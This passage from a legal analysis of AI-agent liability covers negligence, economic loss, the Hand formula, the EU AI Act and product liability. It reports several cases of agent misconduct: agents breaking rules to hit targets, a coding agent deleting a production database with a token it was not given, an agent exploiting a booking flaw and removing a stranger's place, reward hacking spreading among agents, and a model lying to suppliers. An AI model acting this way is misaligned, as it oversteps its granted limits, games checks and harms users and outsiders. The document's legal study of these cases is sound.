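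The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the twelve models. It was 21.2% for GPT-5.5, up from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 on the same scenarios. A shop may therefore get a riskier agent when its vendor switches to a newer model, even if the shop's instructions stay the same.

Li and colleagues ran each scenario with two wordings. One ordered the agent to reach a numerical target ("we must ensure"), and the other only said how much depended on it. Agents behaved somewhat worse when ordered, but of the 189 pairs of runs in which a model cheated at least once, 139 included a violation under the softer wording. A manager who only stressed a target's importance is thus not much better placed than one who demanded it. When later shown their own violations, seven of the eleven models that had committed any judged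 at least 82% of them unethical, so ignorance was usually not the cause. Other AI models scored the runs without human checks, and the scenarios deliberately put agents under pressure, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but not for predicting accidents.

A newer benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), put agents into seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat. Each of the 97 scenarios contained a task that the agent could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by paying an invoice that still lacked a signature. The benchmark varied where the rule appeared, placing it either in the user's instruction or in a company document that the task pointed to. In half of the runs with a rule, the agent could stop at any time. In the other half, its instructions were to finish the task, and it received an automatic message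 to continue if it stopped early. The averages for twelve open models were as follows.

| Where the rule appeared | Agent free to stop | Agent told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% broke it | 8.5% broke it |
| In a company document | 32.2% broke it | 43.6% broke it |

Agents told to keep going had already been shown the text of the rule in 98.3% of their violations of document rules. In 87 of 98 cases that a model examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Often the agent found the normal route blocked and took an emergency route meant for other situations. The worst model broke document rules in 89.7% of the runs in which agents were told to keep going, and the best in 1.0%.

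A returns policy in a PDF is therefore a weak limit for the furniture shop, even if the agent can open the file. A shop that knows this and leaves the rule there has chosen to rely on a weak limit. The vendor may also have contributed, because the encouragement to keep going can come from its built-in instructions, which the shop may never have read. Lee and colleagues found that half of the additional violations happened before any reminder arrived, with only the opening instructions in place. A dispute between the shop and the vendor could easily depend on one sentence in a default prompt.

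### More access than the task needs

PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. In late April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's main database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched login details. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. According to a description of the incident on bubbles.town, someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting live data.

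The deletion took nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), emphasized the agent's written explanation, which listed the safety rules it had violated. Such an explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model writes it afterwards, on request, and it may not match what caused the deletion. The record of the agent's commands is better evidence.

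Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and blamed Railway more, according to a copy on Readwise of what appears to be the same post. Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also acknowledged that its programming interface had until then carried out deletions immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway then stopped the interface from deleting data this way.

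Nobody asked the agent to delete anything, but several parties made the deletion possible. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it, Railway let a token for web domains delete a database, and Cursor's agent went ahead without asking. A car-rental business that lost a day's bookings would naturally turn first to PocketOS, its own supplier. PocketOS could hardly defend itself by saying that the agent was only trying to fix a login problem. It could then try to recover its losses from Cursor or Railway, though its contracts with them and its own mistake with the token could limit its claim. Railway arguably had the easiest fix, since a delay before deletion protects customers from mistakes by both people and agents.

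In the Australian booking case, an agent harmed a stranger while carrying out its user's request. The user, identified only as Andrew in The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude. He asked it to get him into a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. He later asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the system let customers cancel each other's places, and it removed someone from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

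Moving one person up a waiting list moves someone else down, so the request itself affected a stranger's interests. Andrew presumably wanted the agent to watch for cancellations, but he did not say so. He wrote the objective and ran the agent for himself, which made him both the user and the deploying business. If he already knew how the agent had obtained the earlier bookings, his second request looks considerably worse than his first. The company behind the booking system left the flaw open, which might matter in a dispute about who should bear the cost, but that did not entitle anyone to exploit it. The stranger lost a place in a queue, which is probably too little to sue over, but the same sequence would be a serious case if the waiting list were for surgery.

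### A shopping agent the site's owner does not want

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agent did what its users asked, but the website's owner objected. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions on where to go next, according to the court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise such products. Perplexity then declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

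Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant off Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the federal statute, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers. In their view, the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

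Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the court confined its ruling to the facts before it and left open the question of liability under other laws. The ruling also did not end the lawsuit. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon said it remained confident and was considering its next steps.

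The reasoning is better for vendors than for users. If the user is the one who enters the site, the user has to deal with the owner's objection, yet Amazon sent its objection to Perplexity, and many shoppers will never have heard of it. The reasoning also gives little weight to Perplexity's servers having chosen the steps. This seems fair when the agent buys the kettle its user asked for. Applied to the gym, it would make Andrew the intruder, although he only wanted to exercise and the agent chose to intrude. Australian courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and an American court could distinguish the two situations by asking whether the agent stayed within what its user had requested.

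### Agents that copy each other's shortcuts

Some businesses run many agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test what happens when one such agent cheats. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code, and the only way to pass it was a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or accept failure.

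When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they had a shared file listing what each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work, although their instructions had not changed. A third of the team agents cheated while the file was still empty, before they had an example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

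Catching cheats did not reliably stop more agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first exposure if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. The cheating did not always last, since every agent in those networks followed the rule on the next problem.

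Many of the figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them concern programming. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the arrangement is worryingly similar to a customer-service department. Suppose the shop runs ten agents that can read each other's closed complaints. One discovers that it can close a complaint by marking it "customer satisfied" without replying. The system counts this as a success, and the others start doing the same.

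Whoever designed the shared record and the measure of success is then more responsible than whoever wrote the instructions, which may have had nothing wrong with them. The designer is usually the vendor, but may be a shop that builds its own reports. Testing one agent by itself would not have revealed the problem. A shop that spots the first false closure should hide it from the other agents, because they will imitate it, but keep a copy for people to inspect, because a court will want it as evidence.

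### Refusing refunds within the €200 limit

Under EU law, a consumer who buys goods online can generally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the seller must refund the money. Suppose 300 of the furniture shop's customers write in time one month to cancel orders worth €120 on average. The agent, which was instructed to keep refunds low, wrongly tells them that the shop does not take back opened furniture and offers each a €20 voucher. Two hundred customers accept. The shop has kept €24,000 that it should have refunded, and has given out €4,000 in vouchers.

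The agent never came near its payment limit. A cap can stop the shop from losing money on overly generous payments, but it cannot detect a payment the agent should have made and didn't. Refunds are down and complaints close within a minute, so every figure on the shop's dashboard improves and nobody has a reason to investigate.

The customers have a claim against the shop and do not need to prove that it was careless, because the right to a refund comes with the purchase. Those who accept a voucher probably keep that right, since consumers cannot sign it away and the agent misled them about it. A consumer authority could also act against the shop. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the company did so by mistake. So the shop cannot defend itself by saying that it never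 told the agent to deny anyone's rights.

Whether the shop can pass some of the cost to the vendor depends partly on who wrote the agent's instructions and how the vendor's software handled them. If the shop wrote "keep refunds low" itself and added nothing about the law, most of the responsibility seems to be the shop's. The vendor seems more responsible if it supplied that wording as a default, or sold the agent on a promise to cut refunds by 40%. The same is true if the shop wrote "always grant refunds the law requires" but the vendor's software put that sentence in a background document and told the agent to close every complaint. The vendor also sees many shops, so if refusals jump at all of them after an update, it has a warning that no single shop could have had. Ignoring that warning would count heavily against the vendor under the legal test of reasonable care. The model's developer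 is less directly involved, but published results such as Opus 5's $8.54 make it harder for anyone in the chain to call this behaviour unforeseeable.

The same objective can also harm people who aren't customers, as it harmed the neighbour under the wobbling wardrobe. The €20 and the advice about bolts were cheap, quick and well within the limit. Unlike the customers, the neighbour has no purchase to cancel and has to show that somebody was careless. The shop could have prevented both kinds of harm by sending an employee every refusal in the first 14 days and every complaint that mentions furniture coming loose, although its refund figures would then have looked worse.

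## When has a provider been negligent?

A provider has been negligent if it took less care than a reasonable company in its position would have taken, and so caused a foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. After a bodily injury, it is usually hardest to show what the company should have done differently. Claims for lost money often fail before reaching that question, because companies mostly have no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. The same test applies to the business that deploys an agent, though the precautions available to it may differ from the provider's.

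In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, where courts have not yet settled whether software counts as a product.

### What the injured neighbour has to prove

The neighbour hit by the falling wardrobe could sue the shop, the agent vendor and the model developer. He would have to prove that each of them owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused him a recoverable loss.

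A company can owe a duty of care to someone with whom it has no contract. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords allowed a woman to sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her, because manufacturers should consider the people their carelessness could foreseeably injure. A shop that advises customers on steadying tall furniture can easily foresee that bad advice could injure someone standing near the furniture. So can a vendor that sells agents to furniture shops. The model developer's duty is more debatable, because the developer knows only that businesses will use its model for many kinds of work.

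The shop may have breached its duty by letting the agent close complaints about unstable furniture without showing them to anyone. The vendor may have breached its duty by shipping an agent that never passes such complaints to a person, and the developer may have breached its duty by testing its model badly or ignoring reports of dangerous advice. A court judges each company by what it knew or should have known at the time, not by what the accident revealed.

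The neighbour then has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the accident. This is hard when the precaution is human review, because an employee with 300 refunds to approve before lunch may click through all of them, and the shop could argue that a review would have changed nothing. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it automation bias. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May 2026 update of Singapore's framework includes case studies of how organisations deal with it.

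The harm must also be closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct careless. A stranger's crime can complicate that connection, which matters most when someone hijacks an agent.

### How precisely must a company foresee the harm?

Nobody at the shop foresaw that the agent would answer a report of a wobbling wardrobe with €20 and a tip about bolts, but anyone there could have foreseen that bad safety advice would eventually hurt somebody. The result may therefore depend on how specifically the court describes the risk. As Abungu (2026) points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, plaintiffs tend to describe the risk in general terms, while defendants tend to describe the exact chain of events.

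Abungu's article covers personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents under American law. Some states make foreseeability part of the duty question, so a claim can fail before a court examines what the developer did. Abungu wants courts to accept at the duty stage that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and causation, which keeps bizarre accidents outside the developer's liability. According to Abungu, Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm.

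His justification is that developers partly create the unpredictability themselves. They make what he calls abstraction choices, favouring performance over systems that people can understand and predict, and he thinks it unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. The argument is only partly convincing when applied to the model itself, because nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model whose reasoning people can fully follow. It is much stronger when applied to the agent built around the model, because somebody chose to let the agent answer safety complaints without approval and could have required approval instead.

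In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty but objects that it doesn't divide the fault between several parties. The shop, the vendor and the developer could all foresee some bad advice, but the neighbour still has to show what each did wrong.

### Why lost money is often not enough

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent falsely tells a timber supplier that a competitor has quoted 20% less, much as Opus 5.5 did in its simulated vending business. The supplier lowers its price and loses €15,000. It can sue the shop, because the two have a contract and the shop's agent misled it. But it has never dealt with the vendor that built the agent, and probably has no negligence claim against that vendor.

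Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from an injury to the claimant's body or property. The neighbour can recover his lost wages because they follow from his broken leg, whereas the supplier's lost profit follows only from a bad bargain. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. A lender relied on the report to give the client credit and lost money, but could not recover it from the accountants in negligence.

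Courts have several reasons for this rule. One is that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. If an agent deletes a car-rental firm's bookings, travellers miss meetings and hotels lose guests, and liability for all these losses would be out of proportion to the mistake. Another is that businesses can use contracts and insurance to deal with such risks beforehand, though this reason is weak when the loss falls on an outsider who has never heard of the agent.

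The rule has exceptions, particularly where the defendant invited the claimant to rely on what it said. Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss on that basis. National laws also differ, and French law has no such general rule. Courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property, so they could treat the loss in a case like PocketOS as either property damage or purely financial loss.

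Agents mostly handle money, messages and records, so the rule bars many of the claims they are likely to cause. Ramakrishnan's main example is a sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. A human seller would be liable for deceit, but the software can't be, and the developer did not intend to deceive anyone. Under existing doctrine, the victim may therefore have no claim in tort, a gap Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole".

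He proposes a narrow new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to prevent financial loss, or even to prevent other people's fraud, as far too broad, because it could apply to a teacher whose pupil later used his coding skills to cheat someone. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court upheld a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee, even though the victims of his fraud had lost only money. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud.

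The comparison works well when test results are public. A vendor that picks a model which has repeatedly lied to suppliers in simulations is in much the same position as the bank. The comparison works less well for a model with a clean record. The duty is also still a proposal, so for now the timber supplier would do best to sue the shop.

### The Hand formula

Breach is a question of which precautions a company should have taken. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a way of answering it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Under his formula, a company must take a precaution if

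B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the neighbour's injuries come to €90,000. An employee who checked the agent's refunds would have noticed a €20 refund for a wobbling wardrobe and sent a fitter. The check costs the shop €5,000 a year. If the yearly probability of such an accident is 2%, the expected loss is €1,800, which is less than the cost of the check, so the shop may skip it. At 10%, the expected loss is €9,000 and skipping the check is negligent. The threshold is about 5.6%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the check.

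However, the neighbour can instead propose any other precaution that would have prevented the harm to him, including a cheaper one or one the vendor should have taken. The costs in the last two rows below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Precaution | Yearly probability | B per year | P × L per year | Must the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop checks all refunds | 2% | €5,000 | €1,800 | No |
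| Shop checks all refunds | 10% | €5,000 | €9,000 | Yes |
| Shop checks only complaints about unstable furniture | 2% | €500 | €1,800 | Yes |
| Vendor makes the agent forward such complaints, in 400 shops | 2% in each shop | €60,000 | €720,000 | Yes |

A risk too small to justify a full check in one shop can thus be too large for the vendor to ignore, because the vendor pays for the fix once and protects every shop's customers and neighbours. This is probably the most useful result of applying the formula to agents, because it gives a court a reason to treat the companies in the chain differently.

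The obvious weakness is that nobody knows P, and benchmark results do not provide it. The shop's own logs are better evidence, but a shop that has never looked at them has no estimate. A court should not let the shop benefit from failing to look, and can ask what a reasonable shop would have found out.

The calculation also assumes that the check works. If a bored employee catches only half of the dangerous cases, the benefit at 10% falls to €4,500 and the full check is no longer worth its cost. B should also include indirect drawbacks, such as slower refunds for every customer. Ramakrishnan similarly points out that models in general benefit many people who never pay the developer. He thinks it is easier to take account of these benefits under negligence than under stricter rules.

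Some obligations don't depend on costs. A consumer who cancels within 14 days is entitled to a refund even if checking the agent's refusals would cost the shop more than the refunds are worth. The formula is also more useful for comparing precautions than for deciding whether the shop should use an agent for safety complaints at all.

Juries may never see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A lawyer can argue from the arithmetic, but a jury that finds the shop's attitude callous may not care much about the difference between 5% and 6%.

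### What reasonable companies do, and what they promise

When costs and probabilities are uncertain, courts look at what other companies do. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners had fitted the radios that would have warned the crews, but Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

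Agents are too new for providers to have settled on many standard practices. Raji and Bashir cite a KPMG survey in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% in early 2025 to 42% in the third quarter. Practice is more settled for coding agents than for most others. Yao notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can require approval before they run commands or use the network. A vendor of a similar tool without any such controls would have to explain why. But these controls mostly address technical risks, and do not necessarily stop an agent from signing a contract or accusing somebody of fraud.

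A provider's own documents may be more useful to a plaintiff than industry practice. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. If a developer has promised to test each model for deception and then skips the test, it would find it hard to argue that the test was unreasonable. Ramakrishnan goes further, arguing that developers' voluntary commitments to governments help to justify a new duty of care, because the governments sought them partly to protect potential victims.

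Courts should still distinguish an ambitious internal goal from a safeguard that the company told others they could rely on. If every missed internal target counted as negligence, companies would set low targets. Ramakrishnan himself warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

A vendor's manual can also help the vendor. If it includes an instruction to have an employee read every safety complaint, and the furniture shop never did, the manual is evidence against the shop. This evidence is weaker if the vendor knew that almost no customer followed that instruction.

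### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes close to setting a written standard of care for high-risk systems. Providers, in the Act's narrower sense, must manage risks throughout the system's life, enable logging, design for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs.

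These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. An injured person can still cite the duties as a sign of what careful companies should do, but a company can reply that legislators thought companies needed more time.

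The furniture shop's agent is probably not high-risk, so even after 2027 the Act will impose few duties on the shop or its vendor. Both must support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the 2026 regulation softened. Since August 2026, the vendor has also had to design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

One new provision does resemble a negligence test. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits providers from marketing systems that foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images and lack reasonable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Courts could apply the same reasoning to other foreseeable misuse, although the prohibition covers only sexual material.

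### Guidance from Singapore and the UK

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the digital ministry's launch statement of 22 January, describes the voluntary framework as guidance on technical and other measures for deploying agents responsibly. The framework advises enforcing limits in the tools wherever possible, which is particularly relevant to breach. If a vendor left the €200 limit in the instructions when the payment tool could have enforced it, a plaintiff can argue that a published and fairly cheap precaution was available.

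In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. The authority advises businesses to test agents before use, monitor them and correct problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

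One of the authority's examples is an agent that processes refunds. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the customers' legal and contractual rights. The authority does not ask for a person to approve each refund, so regular sampling might be enough. A shop that refused 300 valid cancellations without ever looking at a sample would clearly have failed this test. It could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate the customers.

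### When breaking or following a rule decides the case

In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as a breach of the duty of care, under a doctrine called negligence per se. The statute must be meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff, who still has to prove causation. German law has a comparable rule for statutes that protect individuals, which can cover purely financial loss. Whether particular duties in the AI Act qualify under the German rule is unsettled.

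The requirement of a matching purpose excludes some breaches. Suppose the vendor forgot to tell customers that they were writing to an AI agent. That would breach the Act, but it would not win the neighbour's case, because the duty exists to prevent people from being misled about what they are talking to, and his complaint is about a wardrobe. The shop's failure to follow the British guidance would not win his case either, because the guidance concerns consumers and is not a statute. A court could still treat the missing reviews as evidence that the shop was generally careless with its agent.

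Complying with safety rules helps a company's defence less than breaking them harms it. Courts usually treat a safety rule as a minimum, so compliance is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence unless the legislature has made it one. This seems right for agents, because people writing a general rule can't anticipate what a particular shop will know. If a shop has already received three reports of falling wardrobes, it cannot justify ignoring a fourth on the grounds that no regulation required it to read the report.

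### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard designed for AI agents. A developer meets it, and so has taken reasonable care, if the agent's design makes it behave, in certain respects, like a person working with someone else on a shared plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people's plans fit together when they act jointly. Yao uses the theory to find the point at which an agent stopped doing what the user had agreed to. He does not claim that software shares intentions with its user.

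The standard has four requirements:

- Before any action that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party, the agent describes the action and waits for confirmation.
- When someone may rely on its recommendation, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During longer tasks, the agent periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
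- The company that controls the logs keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, approvals and actions.

Yao's leading example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not afford that, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had approved the goal but had no chance to reject the method, and one confirmation request would have prevented the problem. The Australian gym agent would also fail the test, since it took away a stranger's place without asking and could not give it back.

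The standard is harder to apply to agents that run for days. Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent on Friday to find new chair suppliers, and gives it access to email and a budget of €10,000. By Sunday night it has written to forty companies, and one of them wants a two-year commitment by midnight. The approval given on Friday doesn't show whether the manager would accept this offer. Yao acknowledges that a single permission prompt at the start does little once an agent has been acting for some time. The agent would have to wait for the manager, and the shop might lose the deal. That risk is reasonable because it prevents the agent from committing the shop to a two-year contract without the manager's knowledge.

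Problems that build up over several steps are harder to catch. None of the forty emails looks important, but five of them promise a trial order of €3,000, so together they exceed the budget by half. The same thing happened with the €600 refund in three instalments. A confirmation rule therefore has to apply to totals as well as to individual steps. But if the agent asks before every email that might affect a third party, the manager will soon approve everything without reading it. Yao concedes that users may get used to such prompts and that nobody has yet tested the standard empirically.

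His other suggestions suit long tasks better because they don't depend on a person staying attentive through dozens of messages. Permissions can expire unless renewed, the agent can be limited to a fixed number of tool calls, and a separate program can check its work. A developer could also reduce the need for confirmation by making actions reversible, as Railway did when it stopped its interface from deleting data immediately.

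Asking for confirmation also protects users more than outsiders. Andrew might well have clicked "yes" if the agent had offered to cancel somebody else's place. The stranger would still have lost the place, with more of the blame on Andrew and less on the agent's maker. Yao addresses part of this problem, arguing that a user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may take on more of the fault, but that this does not excuse a design that lets an agent publish false accusations about other people.

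These features are useful to a court mainly because they are easy to check. A judge can establish whether an agent had a spending limit more easily than whether its model was good enough. Of the four, the logging requirement is the most valuable to an outsider, who starts with no evidence. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or incomplete in ways that favor it, or make that company prove its case. But a vendor could install all four features badly, so a court should also ask whether they worked.

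### Can the accident itself prove carelessness?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold AI companies strictly liable under current law. He told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that plaintiffs would instead have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. This is hard while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable safety practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

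In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, notes that developers often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. She told Axios that courts don't always need to know. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the car's data.

Calo and Lior disagree less than it seems, because inferring negligence from an accident is still a way of proving it, and the common law has long allowed it. A passer-by hit by a barrel of flour falling from a warehouse window does not have to show which worker let go. Courts usually require that such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and that the defendant was in control. Both conditions are hard to apply to agents, since even a well-tested agent sometimes makes mistakes and control may be spread over three companies.

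Ramakrishnan proposes a version that accounts for the first difficulty. If a model clearly malfunctions, by doing something like an intentional tort or by plainly violating legitimate safety expectations, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. He thinks victims of such malfunctions would usually find evidence eventually, but the cost of searching for it may force them to settle for too little or give up.

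This would help the owner of a deleted database much more than the neighbour. Telling a customer to tighten the bolts is not outrageous, and an overworked human clerk might have written the same thing. The neighbour would need the shop's complaint records, the vendor's default instructions and perhaps an expert on furniture.

### Treating the agent like an employee

The neighbour would have less to prove under vicarious liability, the kind employers have for their employees, because it applies even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee well. Lior proposed treating AI similarly in 2020. As Ramakrishnan describes this, users and developers would be liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person had done it. The neighbour would then only have to show that a careful clerk would have handled the complaint differently.

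Ramakrishnan accepts that this would close the gap for fraud but raises several objections. Employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, so the doctrine may not apply if an agent buying party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Courts would also need a standard for when a model is "careless". Comparing a diagnostic model with doctors stops working once nearly all doctors use that model, and for some tasks, such as running an entire smart home, no suitable comparison exists.

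His best objection is that employer-style liability can distort a developer's incentives. Suppose a developer can prevent misuse of a dangerous hacking ability either by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities before they get access. If the developer is liable for the model's mistakes but not for other failures, it has a reason to prefer the training even where identity checks work better. Ordinary negligence avoids this distortion because a court can look at everything the developer did. Keeping negligence alongside employer-style liability would cover the other failures but would not remove the incentive to prefer training.

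These objections are stronger against developers than against the furniture shop. People have handled furniture complaints for a long time, so a court can easily say what a careful clerk would do. The shop also directs the agent's work and benefits from it, and the British consumer regulator already compares agents to employees. For businesses that deploy agents, extending that comparison to cover injured outsiders would be a fairly small step, though a court might prefer to leave it to the legislature.

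Yao also borrows from employment law, but with a different result for users. Someone who hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Yao treats a user who only states a goal the same way, and shifts responsibility towards the developer or deploying business that left the agent without limits. He compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", a trip entirely for the employee's own purposes. In that case, the user would owe nothing and the developer would face strict product liability. This approach works well for the man who wanted to go to Davos, but less well for Andrew, who was also the deploying business.

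### When everybody was careful

The objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose avoid the question of whether an agent can be careless. Ramakrishnan quotes them as favouring negligence for its flexibility. Under this approach, the court asks what care a reasonable shop would have taken in using the agent, not what the agent "intended" when it offered €20. A shop that replaces a clerk with an agent should not owe its customers and their neighbours less care than before, and an objective standard makes it easy to hold the shop to that.

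Donald Hawthorne of the law firm Carter Ledyard asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence has always left some victims without compensation, since careful drivers also hit pedestrians. But one agent may work in thousands of businesses at once. Suppose the vendor takes every precaution that the Hand formula requires, and the yearly probability of a serious accident in each business falls from 2% to 0.3%. Across 1,000 businesses, about three serious accidents would still happen every year. The victims could not show that anybody was careless, so they would bear the loss themselves unless the law made someone pay regardless of fault.

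## When does an agent count as a defective product?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by an unsafe product even if the manufacturer was careful, so people can be compensated when they would get nothing under negligence law. From 9 December 2026, EU law expressly extends this rule to software, including AI agents. The EU rule covers injuries, damaged belongings and lost private data. It excludes most business losses and nearly all purely financial ones, which are probably the losses agents cause most often. In the United States, courts have not yet agreed on whether software is a product.

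### What is in force, and where

As of 5 December 2026, claims in the EU still fall under national laws that implement a directive from 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

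A directive needs national legislation to take effect, and several countries are late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will probably be three weeks late, since its bill would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

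These delays matter to victims because a person generally can't rely on a directive itself when suing a private company. An Austrian court would have to read Austria's existing law in line with the new directive as far as the wording allows. Where the wording doesn't allow it, an injured Austrian would have only the 1985 rules and perhaps a claim against the state for implementing the directive late.

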